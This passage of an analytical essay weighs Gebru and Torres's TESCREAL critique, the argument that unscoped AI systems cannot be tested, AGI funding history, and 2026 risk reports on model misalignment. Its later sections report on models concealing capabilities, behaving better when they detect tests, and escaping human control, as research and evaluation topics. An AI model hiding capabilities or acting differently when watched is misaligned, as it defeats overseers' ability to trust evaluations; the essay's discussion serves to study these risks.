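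Solana says that Gebru was a partner of Lesan with a strong interest in its success, and that she didn't mention this. If so, she should have told her audience. The omission matters most for the claim about funding, because small companies fail to raise money for many reasons and a partner is not the best judge of which one applied. It doesn't make her wrong about the quality of the translations, and Solana agrees that Facebook's were not very good.

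### Why a system for everything can't be tested

Gebru and Torres use the term "unscoped system" for a system without a defined task or setting. According to Jaiswal's summary, they argue that nobody can design suitable tests to show what such a system should and should not be used for.

A made-up case, which isn't Gebru's, puts numbers on the difficulty. A clinic wants a program to translate its appointment letters into Amharic. It picks 1,000 sentences at random from letters it has sent, and a bilingual nurse finds no serious error in any of the translations. If the program got a share *p* of such sentences seriously wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance of a clean result would be:

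*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰*

That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The clinic can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate of serious errors is below about 0.3%. The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.

The result applies only to sentences like those in the sample. The clinic can't rely on it for a psychiatric interview or a rental contract, and it becomes less reliable even for letters if the clinic starts to offer surgery and writes about that. A system for "any task" has no population of tasks to sample from. A tester could list some tasks and sample from those, but the error rate would apply only to that list. Testing 10,000 tasks separately, with 1,000 checks each, would take ten million checks, and users would soon think of a task that wasn't among them.

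Gebru's step from "untestable" to "unsafe" requires the further assumption that a builder must show a product is safe before people rely on it, as is ordinarily the rule for bridges and medicines. The phrase "inherently unsafe practice" makes most sense under that rule, since she is criticizing the attempt to build AGI, which doesn't require predicting what a finished AGI would do.

She still makes the argument, and in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) her example is Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates speech. Doctors have used it for patient notes, and it has been known to invent text. In one case, she says, a remark about a man wearing a necklace became a statement that he was carrying a "terror knife" and had killed people. Without the recording, nobody can check what the speaker said. Gebru blames the habit of building one giant model for everything and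 says that older speech recognition didn't make up whole passages. However, Whisper's task is fairly narrow, and a hospital could test it on a sample of its own recordings. The example is therefore better evidence against using large models carelessly than against systems without a defined task.

### Her conclusion

Gebru wanted her audience to stop pursuing AGI rather than try to make it safe. According to Solana, she insisted that "we need to just stop", and Arthur's team also heard a "resounding no" to making AGI safe. This put her at odds with much of AI safety. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the AGI movement of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability, and at Middlebury she called "safe AGI" a manipulation of rhetoric. She said at Stanford that "We build what we want to build", and at Middlebury that talking about machines escaping human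 control as if nobody had decided to build them takes responsibility away from the companies that did.

At Stanford, she called for "well-scoped, well-defined systems" instead of AGI. Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* quotes her on another occasion as "totally against" the push for generality in machine learning, because people have to work "context by context, community by community". At Middlebury she also called for regulation and collective action, and at Stanford she said the first step was to pay everyone involved properly. She expected many organisations to decide that an ethical version of their product wasn't worth the cost.

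Gebru's preference for defined tasks fit the conference better than her account of the history of eugenics did. Coston's group also wanted public agencies to define their target before they built anything. According to Gebru, the developer of a system meant to do everything can't do that.

### The term TESCREAL up to June 2023

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while drafting their paper. DAIR's *TESCREAL* dates it to 2023, so it was at most about six weeks old when Gebru spoke in Raleigh. Solana's summary includes the acronym, so the keynote was an early public use of it. The Stanford talk followed within a week, and the Stanford Daily's report on it covers eugenics, transhumanism, utopia and apocalypse but doesn't mention the acronym.

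In March, Torres explained the term in a Twitter thread. Journalists soon took it up, and in May Dave Troy linked the ideologies to a rightward turn in Silicon Valley in *Understanding TESCREAL*. Torres (2023) gave a long explanation in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig on 15 June as the last part of the series that had begun in January with Bostrom's email. In it, Torres noted that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while described himself on his Twitter profile as a "TESCREAList". The paper itself did not appear until April 2024, in the journal *First Monday*.

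## Does the argument hold up?

Gebru and Torres published their case in *First Monday* in April 2024, fourteen months after the Raleigh talk and under nearly the same title. They still wanted engineers to give up on AGI, but they now had much more evidence from the writings of leading figures, reporting on who had funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They also acknowledged that people can work on AGI without holding any of the seven ideologies, or even knowing about them. Their claim, as Globaia explains it, is about the people who set the goals and fund the work.

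Some of the paper's new evidence is stronger than the evidence in the talk. The paper cites the chief technology officer of Lesan, the small translation company, who said that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. He has an interest, as Gebru reportedly did, but he was at least in a position to know. The paper also discusses Galactica, which Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense about subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism.

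The history in the paper could be right and the engineering wrong, or the other way round, so its main claims need separate tests.

### Descent from eugenics

The evidence is strongest for transhumanism. In the 1957 essay that popularised the word, Julian Huxley wrote that the human species could "transcend itself" by controlling heredity. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He therefore promoted transhumanism while he was still active in eugenics, and described it in eugenic terms.

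A few identifiable people link transhumanism to the term AGI. They include Goertzel, whose stated aim was "transhuman AGI", and Shane Legg, who suggested the term and later co-founded DeepMind.

Transhumanists didn't invent this ambition, though they may have revived it and attached their own hopes to it. The proposal for the workshop that launched the field of artificial intelligence dates from 1955, two years before Huxley's essay, and its authors already wanted machines to perform "the most advanced human thought activities". Gebru and Torres include the proposal in their own timeline. The line of descent is also weak for effective altruism, which began in Oxford around 2011 with a focus on global poverty and turned to the far future later.

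Even if the whole family tree were correct, rejecting an idea because of its origin would be the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered correlation and regression, and nobody thinks a machine-learning paper is tainted because it uses them. Whether people should build AGI depends on what it would do, and Huxley's presidency is not evidence about that.

Gebru and Torres reply that the attitudes were passed down with the ideas. They cite 1996 messages from the extropians' mailing list, in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence while others worried that the press might call the movement neo-eugenic. They also cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100 and gave points only to those above 120. Jaiswal also points to some members' support for Charles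 Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ.

This reply avoids the fallacy because it is about what people believe now. It shows that some prominent members held ugly views and that an interest in ranking people by intelligence has lasted. It doesn't show how common such views are, because the authors chose the quotations for their content and nobody has compared these groups with, for example, other software engineers or other academics.

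The older eugenics movement and present-day advocates of genetic enhancement also differ over coercion. California's programme sterilised people against their will until 1979. Present-day advocates mostly want parents to be free to choose among embryos, and they say this has nothing to do with the older movement. Their critics answer that parents who choose freely can still be ranking which lives are worth having. That is a serious argument, but it applies much more directly to fertility clinics than to language models.

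The weakest step in the argument is the one from people's attitudes to the systems they build. DAIR writes on its page about the paper that the AGI movement's discriminatory attitudes result in "systems that harm marginalized groups". Yet the facial-recognition systems that Gebru criticised in Gender Shades were built for a narrow task and had no connection with AGI. Unrepresentative data and careless testing are enough to produce such harm, whatever the developers think about the far future.

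### Seven ideologies or one

Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, accepts part of the case for the label. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are to blame for deaths. Yet both think that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely decide the future, and that intelligences descended from ours should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. A name for such shared assumptions is useful to outsiders.

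Brennan objects that Torres attributes the premises of a conversation to everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the same point jokingly, saying that he had never met a cosmist in his life and "apparently I'm great friends with them".

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object from the left. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which supports progressive transhumanism, and Sennesh is a neuroscience researcher. In an essay they later discussed on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), they call the TESCREAL account a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of the ideologies and of the technology elite, but they argue that each philosophy has a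 progressive wing, which the label hides, and that condemning all these philosophies leaves the left with nothing to say about future technology.

The label "conspiracy theory" is unfair to the published paper, because Gebru and Torres don't allege a secret plan and most of their evidence consists of public writings, grants and investments. They answer the charge that they lump different groups together by pointing to the same people, institutions and aims in one group after another. Bostrom, whose long list of affiliations prompted the acronym, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Yudkowsky was an extropian before he founded LessWrong and the institute that worked towards the singularity. Torres has also compared effective altruists with the "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and found the two groups' visions of the future "more or less identical".

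Overlap among movements' leaders is weak evidence that their members overlap. If seven movements had 1,000 members each and were all led by the same 20 people, a chart of the leaders would show complete overlap, even if 98% of each movement's members belonged to no other. Gebru and Torres's examples come mostly from founders, donors and well-known writers. Such examples can support a claim about who directed money towards AGI, but not one about what a typical effective altruist believes.

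The beliefs also come apart logically, and the fear of AI is a good example. Torres presents it as a product of longtermist arithmetic about future people. Brennan replies that people who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100 and don't think the danger is tiny. In that case the future people aren't needed. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a project that lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by one in a million would save:

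*8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives*

in expectation, all of them people who already exist. One can dispute the one in a million, and critics do, but that is a dispute about facts. Someone can reject longtermism and transhumanism entirely and still accept the calculation.

Brennan's own essay ends with a weak argument. Brennan traces Torres's critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress", citing passages in which Torres called for a halt to innovation and an end to economic growth. Even if this is right about Torres, it is another argument from origins, and it doesn't apply to Gebru, who wants engineers to keep building tools for defined tasks. Brennan says in a footnote that the essay is mostly about Torres, and it doesn't address the argument about testing.

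So the label works as a description of a network of founders and funders and the assumptions they argue from, but it is wrong often enough to mislead when used to describe an ideology that seven groups of people share.

### Who drives the race

Mike Solana's most substantial complaint about the Raleigh talk was that Gebru had portrayed people who warn against AGI as obsessed with building it. He pointed out that Bostrom had compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, that Musk had called AGI the greatest danger facing civilisation, and that Yudkowsky was the technology world's best-known advocate of stopping. By spring 2023 Yudkowsky wanted an international ban, enforced by air strikes on data centres if necessary. It is very odd to list him among those driving the race without mentioning his opposition to it.

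Musk is a poor example for Solana to use, though. He backed DeepMind and OpenAI, signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in large AI experiments, and founded another AI company, xAI, three months later. Bostrom's position is also more complicated than the remark about the bomb suggests. In *Superintelligence* he described doom as the "default outcome" of a misaligned AGI, but he still thought an aligned one was worth building.

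The financial record is the best evidence for Gebru and Torres:

- Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- Demis Hassabis won Thiel's backing for DeepMind after the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to work on AI risk, was another early investor.
- Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
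- Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding in 2021. Of this, $500 million came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist whom a court later convicted of fraud.

Some connections are much weaker. Globaia's digest of the paper lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

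Safety advocates have supplied AGI companies with people as well as money. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity within effective altruism, has advertised jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. When effective altruists discussed a recording of Gebru's talk online, one said it was simply incorrect that people worried about AI safety encourage others to work at AGI companies. Another brought up the job board, and the first conceded the point and said they had been thinking of Yudkowsky. Both sides can be right, because "AI safety" covers people who want to stop the companies as well as people who work for them.

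The companies also give safety as a reason to compete. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended its strategy in an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He calls it a "race to the top", in which a company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He says that this is "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". As evidence of good faith, he lists decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as supporting a Californian safety law and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. This reasoning gives a company that fears AGI a motive to keep up with everyone else who is building it, which is roughly what Gebru described, though Amodei may be right that the strategy makes the industry safer.

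It doesn't follow that safety advocates keep the race going. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and Microsoft then made a reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI. After that, companies with no interest in the singularity had an ordinary commercial reason to compete. By September 2026, some of the same people were calling for a slowdown. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training after a series of misalignment incidents, and that several industry leaders thought the danger of losing control urgent enough to slow development generally. Gebru and Torres's claim is well supported if it means that people worried about AGI helped to found, fund and staff the companies, but as an explanation of why the race continues, it leaves out most of the money involved.

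### Whether a general system can be made safe

It is consistent to call AGI a marketing ploy and also too dangerous to build, though Solana thought it incoherent. A medicine can fail to work as advertised and still have serious side effects, and Gebru makes the same kind of complaint about present systems.

A better objection is that engineers can limit how a model is used instead of limiting the model itself. A computer has no defined task either, and nobody certifies one for every possible purpose. A hospital could treat a language model, or Whisper, the same way if it used the model only for the task it had tested. This works for a hospital with the money and patience to do the testing. It doesn't help much with a chatbot that a company offers to everyone for any purpose, because the users choose the tasks and nobody tests them first.

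AI companies have taken another route. They don't try to test every task, but argue that a few catastrophic outcomes are unlikely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, that is, on models that pursue harmful goals their developers didn't intend while doing important work. The assessment rests on eight claims, which fit together roughly like this:

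1. The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about would do little expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that is always present, but that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is harder to exclude, but its expected harm is low.
5. If a model did misbehave in a known or context-dependent way, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.
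6. They would be somewhat likely to do so even if the misalignment were pervasive and unknown.
7. The company has considered the right threats.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately engineered a misaligned model is low.

None of this requires a list of everything a model might do. A safety engineer can argue that a model is too weak to cause a disaster, or that safeguards would catch it, without knowing whether it translates a rental contract correctly. Gebru's argument from missing test sets therefore doesn't settle whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, but it still applies to ordinary errors, because a report of this kind can rate the risk of catastrophe as low and leave open whether anyone should rely on the model for a diagnosis.

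METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought it likely that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing.

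A verdict that depends on limited capabilities stops holding as those capabilities grow. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from models that speed up AI research had been low in July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that such capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

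The methods also have deeper problems. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may detect tests more often than the company believes, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Cotra, who has worked on AI risk for years, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

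Some of the reassurance also comes from use after release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) judged the risk from an earlier model very low but not negligible, partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it could only be gathered after release, so it doesn't meet the standard in Gebru's argument, which requires safety to be shown before use.

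Good tests also don't help if the safeguards aren't switched on. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats over about eleven months. This was an operational failure that had little to do with generality, since the filters had a narrow and well-defined job. A company that built only scoped tools could have made the same mistake.

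Gebru's strong claim, that general systems are inherently unsafe, remains unproven. Nobody has shown that better methods are impossible, and at least one form of argument could work for catastrophic risks. Her more modest claim, that developers are building systems they can't yet show to be safe, has held up well. Much of the best evidence for it now comes from people who work on AI risk, the field she accused of making the project respectable.

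### How others have taken up the critique

By Brennan's account, the term won endorsements in *Scientific American* and the *Financial Times*. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, brought Gebru and Torres together with Anita Say Chan. Her book *Predatory Data* (2025) links eugenicists' methods of collecting data and making predictions to those of today's technology companies, a connection that doesn't depend on the seven ideologies.

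Others have questioned AGI without tracing it to eugenics. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research* pointed out that neither "general" nor "intelligence" has a settled definition in psychology or neuroscience, and called AGI a narrative for advancing whatever technology powerful people already want. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but find that extreme positions about superintelligence weaken AI governance. They want governments to concentrate on who is accountable for a system. That view is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on whether Bostrom's ideas descend from Huxley's.

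Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies machine intelligence, made the broadest criticism in a Religion News Service article in May 2026. He called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". That may answer the complaint about tone, but it doesn't address the history. Lazar could have had the 1955 proposal in mind as one of those strands, and Torres's reply doesn't explain why an ambition that came before transhumanism should count as a product of it.
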